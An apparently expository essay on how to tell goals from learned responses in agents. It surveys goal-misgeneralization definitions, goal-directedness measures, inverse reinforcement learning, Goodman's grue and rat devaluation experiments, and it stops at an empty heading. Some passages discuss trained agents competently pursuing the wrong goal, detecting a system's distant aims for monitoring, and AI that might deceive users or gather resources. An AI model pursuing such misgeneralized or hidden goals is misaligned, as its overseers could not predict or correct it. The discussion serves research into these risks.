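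"Agents and Devices" presents devices as a formal version of Dennett's physical stance. A table that links contexts to moves is closer to the design stance, as are the grid agent's four rules. That is an advantage here, because under the thesis this kind of description takes the place of a goal.

### A definition of goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues built this comparison into their definition of goal misgeneralization to separate agents that competently pursue the wrong thing from agents that stop working. Under their definition, which is stricter than Shah and colleagues', a policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the test environment and its behaviour there is, on average, more probable under the agent description than under the device description.

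To test the definition, they used scripts, not a trained network, to generate four kinds of path on a 20-by-20 grid. Each kind was scored as an agent and as a device, with a lower score meaning a better fit. Shortest paths to the goal in its usual place scored 5.7 as an agent and 20.8 as a device. When the goal's place varied and the path always led to it, the scores were 10.5 and 30.5. Paths that led to the old place after the goal had moved scored 14.1 and 30, so they also count as an agent's, as the definition requires. The fourth kind imitated a policy that has memorised one route and cannot navigate elsewhere, so it wandered at random for 50 steps unless it happened to cross the route. It scored 72 as an agent and 69 as a device, which gave a 7% probability that it was an agent, against more than 99.9% for each of the others.

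Guessing 50 moves at random scores 69.3, so the device description hardly explained the wandering. The test separated predictable paths from unpredictable ones, but not goals from rules. Its devices could respond only to whether the cell ahead was empty, a wall, the start or the goal. A device that could also detect its own position could have used the rule "if the old place is to the right, step right" and predicted the misgeneralizing paths much better.

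The difference matters for the trained agents the definition was meant to cover. One agent learned a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. When they made the end wall passable, the agent kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it got there. Both "it wants to get as far right as possible" and "keep moving right, and jump when something is in the way" fit this behavior. If the class of devices includes the second description, that description may well fit better, and the best-known example of goal misgeneralization would then not meet the definition. Langosco and colleagues did not do the calculation for this agent. They concede that it quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and that a useful prior over goals is generally hard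 to define.

### Comparing a goal with random action

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) also start from the intentional stance. They measure how much better a goal predicts a system's behavior than guessing does, and call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness.

The calculation starts with a candidate utility function U. A system might pursue U well or badly, so for every average utility that it could achieve, one finds the policy that achieves it while acting as randomly as possible in all other respects. (Entropy is the measure of randomness.) Such a policy builds in no assumptions beyond the level of success. From this collection one picks the policy π_U that best predicts what the system actually does, and compares it with guessing:

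MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ ( ln π_U(D) − ln(1/n_D) ) ].

Here π is the system's actual policy, E_π is the average over its behaviour, the sum runs over its decisions D, and n_D is the number of options at each decision.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The utility function gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. For a single decision, the most random policies for a given expected utility make the probability of each move proportional to e^(β × expected utility), where a higher β means the mouse picks the better move more reliably. Setting β to ln 2 gives the two moves weights of 2 and ½, or probabilities of 80% and 20%. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50, compared with ln ½ ≈ −0.69 for guessing. The mouse's score is the difference,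 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a negative β predicts its behavior perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues accept this result because the measure is of how unlikely a level of success or failure is to arise by accident. Doubling all utilities doesn't change the score, because β halves.

The highest possible score is the sum of ln n_D over all decisions, so it grows with the number of decisions. For ten separate choices like the mouse's, the maximum is 6.9. A mouse that gets each of them right 80% of the time scores 1.9, while a perfect mouse that chooses once scores only 0.69. Scores from different tasks therefore cannot be compared directly.

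The measure's main limitation in comparing goals with rules is its baseline. MacDermott and colleagues interpret a score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. But the rule "if the cheese is on the left, go left with probability 80%; if it is on the right, go right with probability 80%" predicts the mouse's behaviour exactly as well as the goal does, and also beats guessing by 0.19. A high score therefore shows that the behaviour isn't random, which people who attribute it to learned responses don't dispute.

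The assumed pattern of mistakes matters here too, and an agent can score low even for the goal it was built to pursue. MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a four-by-ten grid where an agent must get from one top corner to the other without stepping onto the cliff between them, while wind sometimes pushes it up a square. With a single goal square, the best policy scored 37.8 for the task's own reward. A policy that acted at random a tenth of the time scored only 2.4 for that reward, although a utility function that a neural network fitted to its behaviour scored 26.1. The likely reason is that, under the measure's assumptions, serious mistakes are much rarer than minor ones, whereas this policy was as likely to make a mistake beside the cliff as anywhere else.

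### Programs as rules

Jha, Huang and colleagues gave response rules a more favorable test in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025). Their method uses a language model to write many short Python programs that might explain a character's observed actions. It then uses Bayes' rule to weight the programs by how well they fit those actions, and predicts the character's next actions from the best ones. The paper compares this method with others, including one that infers the character's goals and beliefs and predicts the action that suits them, and one that trains a neural network to imitate the character.

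The first test used ten scripted characters in a grid world with coloured blocks. The programs predicted the characters' behaviour significantly better than either alternative, both one step and several steps ahead. They also made better predictions than the alternatives in a new layout without further observation, although they were less accurate than in the original layout. When people acted out the scripts, the programs predicted their next steps about as well as other people could.

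That is the best evidence here that rules can outpredict inferred goals, but the programs were not confined to rules. Some of the scripted characters used a search algorithm to reach, for instance, all the green blocks, and a program could include such a search as well. People remained much better than the programs at predicting a character who was moving all the pink blocks to a corner. In a simulated household where language model agents did chores, the programs again beat goal inference. However, programs that Jha and colleagues restricted to a strict format of states and transitions did significantly worse than free-form code. Code that could mix fixed responses with memory and planning predicted best, so the results don't clearly favor either side of the dispute.

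### What the scores are relative to

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their first counterexample, a mouse is in a grid without cheese, so every route is equally good and aimless wandering is indistinguishable from optimal pursuit. MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that a system scores zero for goal-directedness with respect to any utility function it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that zero is then also the highest possible score, which makes all behaviour equally directed at the cheese. But it would be just as accurate to call all behaviour equally undirected, and that seems right for a wandering mouse.

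The formula's score of zero is harder to defend for a mouse that systematically searches every corner of a maze from which somebody has just removed the cheese. Most people would say that this mouse is looking for cheese, but the formula depends on what its moves can actually achieve, not on what it expects.

Another example replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. Rajcic and Søgaard note that the score depends on how one formalises the situation. If utility depends only on being swallowed, all policies do equally well and the score is zero. If utility can also depend on the side from which the mouse falls in, a mouse that always turns left gets the full 0.69. They grant that first estimating a system's abilities, as *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) does, could in theory deal with some of these cases.

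Their objection about the granularity of goals is harder to answer. One can always add another condition to a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any piece, now or later. Maximum entropy goal-directedness can distinguish a broad goal from a narrow one if the behaviour favours one of them. When MacDermott and colleagues widened the goal on the cliff grid from one square to four, the best policy's score for the official reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9. The score for a fitted utility function stayed between 32 and 36, because the policy always went to the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal described it better. But if no situation in the data distinguishes two goals, their scores are the same.

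MacDermott and colleagues also prove that the measure cannot identify an agent's final goal. If an agent's decisions affect a later outcome only through some earlier state, the agent scores at least as high for the best utility function over the earlier state as for any utility function over the outcome. For example, a system working towards an outcome next week will look at least as directed at the intermediate state it must reach tomorrow. This is useful for monitoring because evidence of a distant aim should appear early, but that evidence doesn't show what the aim is.

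In the last example, two mice can each see the other's choice while making their own. Each choice then depends on the other, so the diagram of causes contains a loop, which the formula does not allow. Rajcic and Søgaard say that game theory can resolve the loop, but only with assumptions about whether the mice compete and what they know, and with calculations that grow exponentially. In practice, each mouse can react only to what the other has already done, so splitting time into steps removes the loop. One could then treat the second mouse as part of the first one's surroundings. This works well enough while the second mouse keeps to its habits, but if it adapts to the first, the score may be of little use for predicting what either will do next.

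Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that these measures show how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system alone. They don't object to using them as heuristics if the assumptions are stated openly. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) similarly argue from reinforcement learning that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference. *The Veto Variable* (2026) counts this dependence as a strength, since the measure makes the interpretation explicit and ties it to stated candidate goals.

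The conclusion seems correct, but less damaging than it sounds. Two observers who agree on the utility function, variables and model of mistakes will get the same score for the same mouse, so the fit is as objective as Dennett thought the success of the intentional stance was. A response rule's score is relative in the same way, as the balloon experiment showed when its devices could respond only to the cell ahead. The relativity of the measures is therefore no reason to prefer rules to goals.

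### Goals and beliefs together

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) include beliefs from the start. They attribute to a system an imagined environment with a signal for success, which the system itself need not receive. The attribution is permissible if the system's policy gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in that environment. The imagined environment doesn't have to resemble the real one, so the mouse searching the empty maze may be acting optimally for a maze that still has cheese in it.

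They also insist that a mechanistic description and a goal-based one are two explanations of the same behaviour, not competing hypotheses. Orseau and colleagues' formula gives each a prior probability of one half, as if only one could be true. The objection is fair, but it affects what the result should be called more than how it is calculated. With equal priors, the logarithm of the odds is the difference between the two description lengths, and one can compare those lengths even when both descriptions are true.

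A system's goals and beliefs are hard to separate. Suppose that a system's first step succeeds nine times out of ten and leads to room X, where action A would bring a second success. When the step fails, it leads to room Y, where only action B brings success. The system cannot tell the rooms apart. If its goal is to succeed at least once, it should choose B, because in room X it has already met that goal. An observer who assumed that it still wanted to succeed from this point on would conclude that it believes it is in room Y, where it ends up only one time in ten. McGregor and colleagues prove more generally that a system that acts optimally for some attributed goal and beliefs will continue to do so if those beliefs are updated on its observations and on the assumption that it has not yet succeeded.

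McGregor and colleagues also prove that every deterministic policy is the uniquely best one for some combination of goal and beliefs, which directly challenges inferring agency from behaviour. They cannot yet say which of the many permissible attributions is better than the others, though they suspect the answer involves limits on memory and computation. *Math for AI safety* (2026) likewise treats defining "goal" precisely enough to measure an AI system's goals as an open problem for mathematicians.

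## Why some goal can be fitted to any behaviour

McGregor and colleagues proved that every deterministic policy is the best one for some combination of goal and beliefs. Even if an observer knows exactly what a system believes, some goal fits whatever the system does, so the theorem doesn't depend on choosing odd beliefs. This looks like a serious problem for goal attribution, because a description that would fit any behaviour gives no information about the system.

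### A utility function for a twitching robot

A simple construction from Rohin Shah, the first author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, produces such a goal. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the system's next action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The policy earns 1 at every step. A system that ever acts differently earns less, so the policy maximises this utility function perfectly.

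Shah gives the example of a robot that just twitches because its motors are connected to a random number generator. If it breaks down one afternoon, it still gets the highest possible utility, because the utility function U assigns 1 to breaking down at exactly that moment. The robot therefore has no reason to guard its power supply, whereas a robot that wanted to twitch as many times as possible would have a reason to. Both maximise a utility function, but only the second seems to have a goal.

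Shah was criticising an argument about dangerous AI. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices between gambles meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it maximised the average value of some utility function. Some people concluded from this that any sufficiently intelligent AI would have goals and would gather resources to pursue them. The twitching robot also maximises a utility function, so the theorem alone cannot support that conclusion. Shah thinks that AI systems may well have goals, but that the argument needs a further premise, such as that people will train them to bring about particular outcomes.

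A utility function is informative when the same outcomes recur. Suppose an agent chooses between every pair of squares on the five-by-five grid. Listing its choices for all 300 pairs takes 300 bits. If the choices never run in a circle, a ranking of the 25 squares determines all of them and takes only about 84 bits. No such ranking exists for an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to get the apple back. But Shah's construction treats each history as a separate outcome, so having the apple after three swaps can rank above having it at the start. Any behaviour therefore fits some ranking of histories, but each number in that ranking determines only one choice.

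For the grid agent, U amounts to the claim that the agent wants to do exactly what it does. Listing the moves that earn 1 takes 1,200 bits, the same as the table, so describing the agent by this goal saves no bits and doesn't help the observer predict any move they haven't already seen.

### Asking for a simple goal

Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts Shah's argument but thinks it leaves out simplicity. Fernandez imagines sending someone a Python program that predicts the twitching robot. One such program prints "twitch" over and over. Another models the whole world and computes which action best brings about the consequences that the robot's twitches have. The second program is longer and predicts no better. Fernandez suggests that a system's behaviour is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it models the system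 as a maximiser. In a looser version, a system seems goal-directed to a person if treating it as a maximiser is that person's best way of predicting it.

Shah replied that this covers too much. Many of his relatives predict what their laptops will do by treating them as if they had a goal, but that is no reason to think the laptops will take over the world. The shortest-program version avoids this objection because it doesn't depend on how much the observer knows about computers. Another commenter objected that in practice, finding out whether the shortest program models a system as a maximiser requires working out how the system behaves, and anyone who can do that could check directly whether it will deceive its users.

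Even so, requiring simplicity rules out the trivial goal fitted to the twitching robot, and the Bayesian comparison of agents and devices excludes trivial goals in much the same way. Simplicity therefore helps to decide whether a system has a goal, but it helps much less in deciding which goal it has.

### Absurd explanations of the grid agent

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an AI system that tries to learn what a person wants by watching what they do. This is called inverse reinforcement learning, because it works backwards from behaviour to a reward function. People make mistakes, so the observer has to infer both the reward function R and the planner p that turns it into a policy. A pair fits the policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy,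 so watching for longer cannot help.

If any planner is allowed, any reward function fits any policy, because one possible planner always produces that policy, whatever the reward is. A preference for short descriptions doesn't rule out such contrived planners.

The grid agent shows why. As before, suppose the four rules take 40 bits, and the goal of reaching yellow takes 100 bits together with its planner. Suppose also that it takes 5 bits to turn the rules into a planner or a reward function, and 2 bits to reverse both. When yellow is to the right and the agent steps right, all of these explanations fit:

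| Planner | Reward | Why the agent steps right | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the four rules, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | It always does, and it wants nothing | 45 |
| Takes the best-paid move | 1 for the move the rules give, 0 for the rest | It likes making that move | 45 |
| Takes the worst-paid move | −1 for the move the rules give, 0 for the rest | It hates making that move, and always does what it hates | 47 |
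| Finds a shortest route to the reward | 1 for reaching yellow | It wants to reach yellow | 100 |
| Does what would be best if the reward were reversed | −1 for reaching yellow | It dreads yellow, and is as bad as possible at avoiding it | 102 |

Rewarding the agent for whatever move it makes is Shah's construction again. Its description took 1,200 bits when it listed every move, but takes only 45 here because the four rules generate the list. That is still 5 bits more than the rules alone, so by Fernandez's test this goal doesn't make the agent goal-directed. But an observer who has already decided that the agent has a goal, and wants the shortest description of it, would choose this goal over reaching yellow.

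The explanation in which the agent wants nothing is the feature-response description written as a planner with no reward. Someone who thinks that goals are shorthand for learned responses can accept this explanation unchanged.

The sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones here partly because the grid is open. With walls, the goal might be the shortest way to generate the agent's moves. The absurd explanations would then be only slightly longer, because they could use the goal as a subroutine, for example "make whatever moves a yellow-seeker would make, and want nothing". Armstrong and Mindermann prove this in general. If a planner and a reward fit the behaviour, applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, and a few more bits turn the policy into one of the absurd pairs. In any reasonable programming language, the absurd pairs are therefore at most a small constant longer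 than the shortest pair that fits. The language has to be reasonable because someone could design one in which the sensible pair is written as the single digit "0".

Reversing the reward causes the most trouble. In the table, the description of an agent that wants yellow is 2 bits shorter than that of an agent that dreads it, which gives odds of 4 to 1 in its favour. Those odds will never improve, because both explanations predict the same move in every possible arrangement.

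Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem. A penalty for slow programs doesn't exclude a planner that ignores the reward, because that planner takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Limiting only the length of the reward function favours the explanation with no reward, while limiting only the length of the planner favours rewarding the agent for its own moves. Requiring the two lengths to be similar would exclude the three shortest explanations in the table, but somebody could then combine two of them, using one in half the arrangements and the other in the rest. Armstrong concedes that two bits of information are enough to exclude all three, but he expects others almost as bad to replace them until the observer has practically specified the sensible explanation by hand.

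For people, Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that the sensible explanation is much longer than the absurd ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more so for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include the exact size of every such bias. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them.

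Critics answer that a long explanation can still be the shortest one available. If people really have desires and a biased way of pursuing them, describing both may be the most compact way to generate their behaviour. That objection seems fair, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of their argument only as a conjecture. But simplicity still wouldn't identify people's desires, because reversing the explanation would take only a couple of bits.

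### How much this damages

All five explanations in the table predict the same 600 moves, but they make different predictions about what the agent would do if someone gave it a perfect planner and left its reward unchanged. An agent that wants yellow would carry on as before, and one that dreads yellow would start moving away from it. An agent that likes making its usual moves would keep making them, and one that wants nothing could do anything.

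This is why the problem is serious for an AI assistant that is supposed to pursue a person's reward better than the person can. Whatever the assistant does, its loss is at least half of the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the evidence. The problem is much less serious for someone who only wants to summarise and predict behaviour. Armstrong regards the division into planner and reward as a way of taking the intentional stance, not as a natural fact about the world.

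Opposite goals can fit the same behaviour even without a perverse planner. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker and has a full house, which Bob can beat only if he holds the two remaining tens. She calls his bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that he is unlikely to hold the tens. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, based on his confident play, that he does hold them. Watching her play when she knows Bob's hand would help only if the observer assumes that she then acts sensibly. Reading the program that makes her decisions might also show which goal she has, if its variable names accurately describe what the variables represent.

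### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Most methods of inverse reinforcement learning fix the planner in advance by assuming that the agent acts optimally, or that it makes mistakes less often when they lose more reward. Either assumption excludes perverse planners and planners that ignore the reward, but still allows an agent that likes making its usual moves, since a perfect planner with that preference would make them too.

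Assuming a fixed planner also makes systematic mistakes look like preferences. Langosco and colleagues' maze agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, and an observer who assumed perfect planning would have to conclude that it wanted to be there. One compromise is to start with a planner that makes random mistakes and adapt it to the mistakes the agent makes repeatedly. Armstrong and Mindermann call an early attempt at this promising. They also point out that people often agree about what other people want. If observation alone cannot determine what someone wants, people must share some assumptions about which desires are likely and which plans are reasonable.

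An observer can also restrict the goals they consider, either to a short list, such as the four balloons in Orseau and colleagues' experiment, or to rewards that depend on where the agent is and not on which move it makes. The observer can then no longer explain a move by saying that the agent likes making it. But a habit can still be described as a goal. The grid agent always moves sideways first, which would also be the best policy if it got a slight extra reward for every step it spent in yellow's column. Restrictions can also exclude real aims. Somebody who wants to keep a promise cares about what happened earlier, which a utility function over momentary states of the world may not capture.

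### Letting the observer choose the environments

Once both kinds of assumption are made, experiments can resolve most of the remaining uncertainty about an agent's goal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that an agent acts optimally and that its reward depends only on its location. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest route to a square x. It may get a reward only at x, or it may also get a smaller reward at another square, y, and pass through y whenever that adds no steps. Rearranging the walls can reveal whether there is a reward at y and roughly how large it is. In one layout, the agent goes to y instead of x if y is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven.

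An observer who can decide where every action leads could measure all the rewards precisely. The observer first pairs up the locations and lets the agent either stay where it is or switch to the other location in the pair. Each choice shows that the agent likes one location at least as much as the other, so every experiment halves the number of candidates for the best location. The same method finds the worst. At each remaining location, the agent then chooses between staying and a gamble that leads to the worst location with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The observer raises or lowers α until the agent is indifferent, halving the range of possible values each time.

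All locations can go through this process at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of locations and of the precision. For 25 squares, it takes five experiments to find the best square and five to find the worst. It takes seven more to measure the others to within a hundredth of the difference between best and worst, for a total of 17.

Amin and Singh concede that nobody has such complete control over a real environment. They also tested an observer who could only build walls in a ten-by-ten maze, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the most accurate method they tried misjudged the value of some square by more than 5. They got good results by choosing each new maze to eliminate as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses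 multiple tasks to identify the reward, and aims to apply it to new tasks instead of copying behaviour in the old ones.

Some ambiguity about an agent's rewards always remains. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. This difference is harmless, like counting in cents instead of dollars. An agent that values every location equally could, by chance, behave like an agent with any other reward.

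Under these assumptions, behaviour can count against a goal. If an agent chooses square A over B, B over C and C over A, the only reward functions that fit these choices value all three squares equally, so they can't predict which it will choose next. If a single informative goal fits the agent's behaviour in many chosen environments, we have therefore learned something about the agent.

The result still depends on knowing the planner. If the planner is unknown, observing the agent in more environments only reveals more of its policy, and the absurd explanations can be fitted to the larger policy too. A trained network also may not act optimally for any goal in an environment that is new to it.

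### What the frog is snapping at

The question of which goal a system has is older than machine learning. In an example from Jerry Fodor, a frog snaps at passing flies. Small black dots in its surroundings are quite often flies, so a frog that aims at black dots catches as many flies as one that aims at flies. The frog's snapping therefore doesn't show which of the two it is aiming at.

Fodor used the example to attack the theory of natural selection. He assumed that the frog aims at one thing or the other. Since both kinds of frog do equally well, natural selection cannot favour the frog that aims at flies, so he argued that it cannot explain what frogs aim at. The philosopher Alex Rosenberg rejects Fodor's assumption because he thinks there is no perfectly precise goal inside the frog for selection to favour. Belrose and Pope adopt this answer and extend it to AI. In their view, evolution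 and training only have to produce systems that behave the right way in every situation they are likely to meet, because such systems are aimed at the right things in every sense that matters in practice.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, agreed with Belrose and Pope about what evolution and training have to achieve, but called their point a very incomplete reply to Fodor. He also rejected the claim that precise goals cannot exist in the physical world. He pointed out that a reductionist could reduce goals to a mechanism inside a system just as well as to patterns in its behaviour.

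Wentworth's complaint about incompleteness seems right. The descriptions "seeks lines" and "seeks yellow things" predicted the same behaviour in Langosco and colleagues' training mazes, but different behaviour in the test mazes. Developers are often wrong about which situations are likely.

An ordinary experiment can also answer part of Fodor's question. If the frog ignores a black pellet flicked past it, "black dots" is the wrong description of what it is after. If it snaps, it may be after black dots, or it may be after flies and mistake the pellet for one. Behaviour cannot distinguish these two possibilities if the frog would snap at the same things either way. In that case, Rosenberg's answer that there may be nothing more to find out is plausible.

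Not knowing whether the frog is trying to catch flies or black dots does not show that it has no goal. It is clearly trying to catch small dark things, not avoid them. Similarly, not knowing whether the grid agent heads for yellow or for red light is no reason to deny that it has a goal. The opposite mistake is to assume that a goal that describes a system well must be the one its designers had in mind.

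How much the remaining uncertainty matters depends on where the candidate goals predict different behaviour. Someone who feeds a frog only flies can ignore whether its goal is to catch flies or black dots. The difference matters if a poisonous black beetle gets into the tank, because a frog whose goal is to catch black dots would try to eat it.

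## Whether the two descriptions make different predictions

Two goals can predict different behaviour, as with the frog and the beetle, but it is less clear that a goal and a list of learned responses ever can. If "it wants flies" is only a short way of listing the frog's responses, the two descriptions should always make the same predictions.

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Attributing a goal to a system abbreviates a set of its responses.
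2. An abbreviation means no more than what it abbreviates.
3. Therefore, the goal and the responses never lead to different predictions.

The first premise is goal reductionism. The second is hard to dispute, since a shop sign that reads "Mon–Fri" gives the same opening days as one that lists all five. But "a set of its responses" could mean either everything the system would do in any situation or only what people have seen it do so far.

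If a system's learned responses include everything it would do, they are its whole policy, and a correct summary of them cannot conflict with them. However, nobody has a full list of those responses to predict from. Even a five-by-five grid has about 5 billion possible arrangements if there are 600 ways to place the agent and the yellow square and each of the other 23 squares can be open or walled (600 × 2²³). An observer who has watched the agent in all 600 arrangements without walls has seen about one in 8 million. The observer could run the network on any of the others, but that would be observing its behavior rather than predicting it, and people most need predictions for situations they cannot stage beforehand.

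If the phrase means only the responses observed so far, the second premise makes the goal useless for prediction. "It wants the yellow square" would mean that the agent made those 600 moves, which implies nothing about a grid with a wall. The same is true of a bare list of the moves. Predicting a new case requires generalizing from the old ones, and the two descriptions generalize differently. The four rules predict each move from the direction of the yellow square, such as a step right whenever yellow is to the right, while the goal predicts whatever move starts a shortest route to the square. These predictions agree on all 600 open grids but can conflict on other grids.

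A goal reductionist can accept all this. Attributing a goal to a system may both summarise what it has done and predict what it will do next, and the prediction can be right or wrong whether or not the network contains a goal. But the reductionist cannot claim that the choice between a goal and a list of rules is only a matter of wording.

### Grue emeralds

More data of the same kind would not show which extension is right. Nelson Goodman (1983) explained why in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, using the invented colour word "grue". An object is grue if someone examines it before some future date t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first implies that an emerald first examined after t will be green, while the second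 implies that it will be blue.

Which description is simpler depends on the language, as with the bit counts for the grid agent. "Grue" seems contrived in English because its definition mentions a date. But speakers of a language that has "grue" and also "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise, would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise". To them, green would be the contrived colour.

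Goodman also told his audience that every word they had heard from him came before the last sentence of the lecture. This regularity had no exceptions, but nobody expected it to continue. He concluded, "Regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere." His own solution was that acceptable predictions use the words people have used in the past to describe and anticipate the world.

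Both kinds of description have grue-like versions. An agent might want yellow on open grids and blue on grids with walls, or it might follow a rule of stepping towards yellow on open grids and away from it on grids with walls. All 600 observed moves fit these descriptions too, so Goodman's problem is no reason to prefer one kind of description to the other.

His solution helps less with a trained network than with emeralds. Training has already determined how the network extends the old cases to new ones, and the observer has to guess the result, which depends on the network's inductive biases. Words that have worked well for people may not match the features the network uses. People have long used "yellow" successfully to describe colours, but some of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents found yellow lines using only the green channel.

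### A wall across the grid

The grid's columns are numbered from the left and its rows from the top. The agent starts in column 1, row 3, and the yellow square is four steps to the right, in column 5, row 3. A wall is then added in column 3, covering rows 2 to 4 and leaving a gap at the top and another at the bottom.

Under the four rules, the agent steps right to column 2 and then keeps pushing against the wall, because yellow is still to the right. Assuming the agent can detect walls, the goal description predicts a detour. The shortest detour takes two steps up or down to clear the wall, four right and two back to row 3, or eight in all.

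Suppose the agent takes eight steps. Someone who prefers rules can add a patch, "if blocked, go up". The agent then steps right once, goes up twice, crosses to column 5 along the top row and comes down twice, which is also eight steps. If the wall is extended to cover rows 1 to 4, leaving a gap only at the bottom, then under the patched rules the agent would go up to the top row and get stuck. The goal description needs no change and again predicts eight steps, now along the bottom row.

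Adding another rule, "if you cannot go up either, go down", does not help. The agent would step down one square, go up again, and move back and forth between the top two squares of column 2 forever. It needs some memory, such as a rule to follow the wall all the way back down after a dead end. With that rule it reaches yellow, but it takes 12 steps.

| Description | Wall over rows 2 to 4 | Wall over rows 1 to 4 |
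|---|---|---|
| Four rules | Stuck in row 3 | Stuck in row 3 |
| Rules with "if blocked, go up" | 8 steps | Stuck in row 1 |
| Rules that also follow the wall back from a dead end | 8 steps | 12 steps |
| Goal of reaching yellow by a shortest route | 8 steps | 8 steps |

The table lists only predictions, and the goal's could be wrong. An agent that learned only on open grids might well push against the first wall it met. The four rules would then have been right, and someone who prefers goals would have to amend theirs to something like "it wants yellow but cannot detect walls". Either description can be made to fit any single result afterwards, so only a correct prediction made before the test counts in its favour. If the agent does find its way round the wall, the goal will have correctly predicted its behaviour in both layouts without amendment.

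The patched rules can also predict more than the goal. With the first wall there are 18 shortest routes, nine over the top and nine under the bottom. Adding "sideways first" to the goal leaves one route over the wall and one under it, so the goal still doesn't determine which way the agent turns at the wall. The patched rules predict that it goes up. If the agent always goes up, the patched rules describe its behavior in that layout better, although they fail on the next one.

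A defender of rules could still choose a cleverer feature, such as a square's walking distance, which is the number of steps from there to yellow, going round any walls. The single rule "step to the neighbouring square with the smallest walking distance" then predicts eight steps in both layouts, and a shortest route in every other layout where yellow is reachable. But applying this rule means working out the shortest routes, so it contains a planner, as Orseau and colleagues' interpreter does. Rules are an alternative to the goal only if they are limited to features that an observer can identify without working out where the moves lead.

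### Rats that no longer want the food

Rival explanations can fit the same behaviour for decades if nobody finds a case where they make different predictions. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, give the example of learned helplessness. Dogs that had received uncontrollable shocks later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. One explanation was that the dogs had learned that their actions made no difference. The other was that passivity is the default under prolonged shock, and that animals learn to suppress it when they can end the shocks. Both explanations predicted the result of every shock experiment. Their predictions differed for rats that could end their shocks by turning a wheel while researchers silenced the brain region thought to suppress passivity. Those rats still learned to turn the wheel, but in a new escape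 task the next day they were as passive as rats that had never had control, as the second explanation predicted.

Psychologists use a similar test, called outcome devaluation, to distinguish goals from habits. A hungry rat in a box presses a lever and gets sugar pellets. It may press because it wants pellets and has learned that pressing produces them. Or the pellets may simply have strengthened a link between the box and pressing, so that being in the box now triggers the response. Both descriptions predict that the rat will keep pressing as long as it is hungry and pellets keep coming.

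*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) reported a way to distinguish the two descriptions. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the experiment. The experimenters first trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then gave one group pellets followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which made the rats ill, and repeated this until the rats ate fewer pellets. For a comparison group, the pellets and the illness were not paired. Finally, all the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer produced anything. The rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less than the others.

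The last stage has to take place without pellets. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) explains that this ensures the rat never gets a pellet it dislikes as a result of pressing. If it did, the bad taste could weaken the link between the box and pressing, and the habit description would also predict a decline. A rat that presses less under these conditions must be combining two things it learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are now unpleasant.

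Two simple learning programs show the difference. Suppose a pellet is worth 1 during training and −1 after the illness, the values that *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* uses to simulate the experiment. The first program stores a single number for pressing, which is about 1 after training. Eating pellets somewhere else doesn't change this number, so the program keeps pressing. The second program stores the fact that pressing leads to a pellet, and separately stores the value of a pellet. When that value falls to −1, the calculated value of pressing falls too, and the program stops pressing. Before the illness, the two programs could behave identically.

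Adams later found that the amount of training matters. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* summarises the classic result that animals respond to the devaluation after moderate training but not after extensive training. An overtrained rat keeps pressing the lever for food it would refuse to eat. So the goal description better predicts what a moderately trained rat will do, and the habit description better predicts what an overtrained one will do, although both rats press the lever for food during training.

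### What the devaluation test can miss

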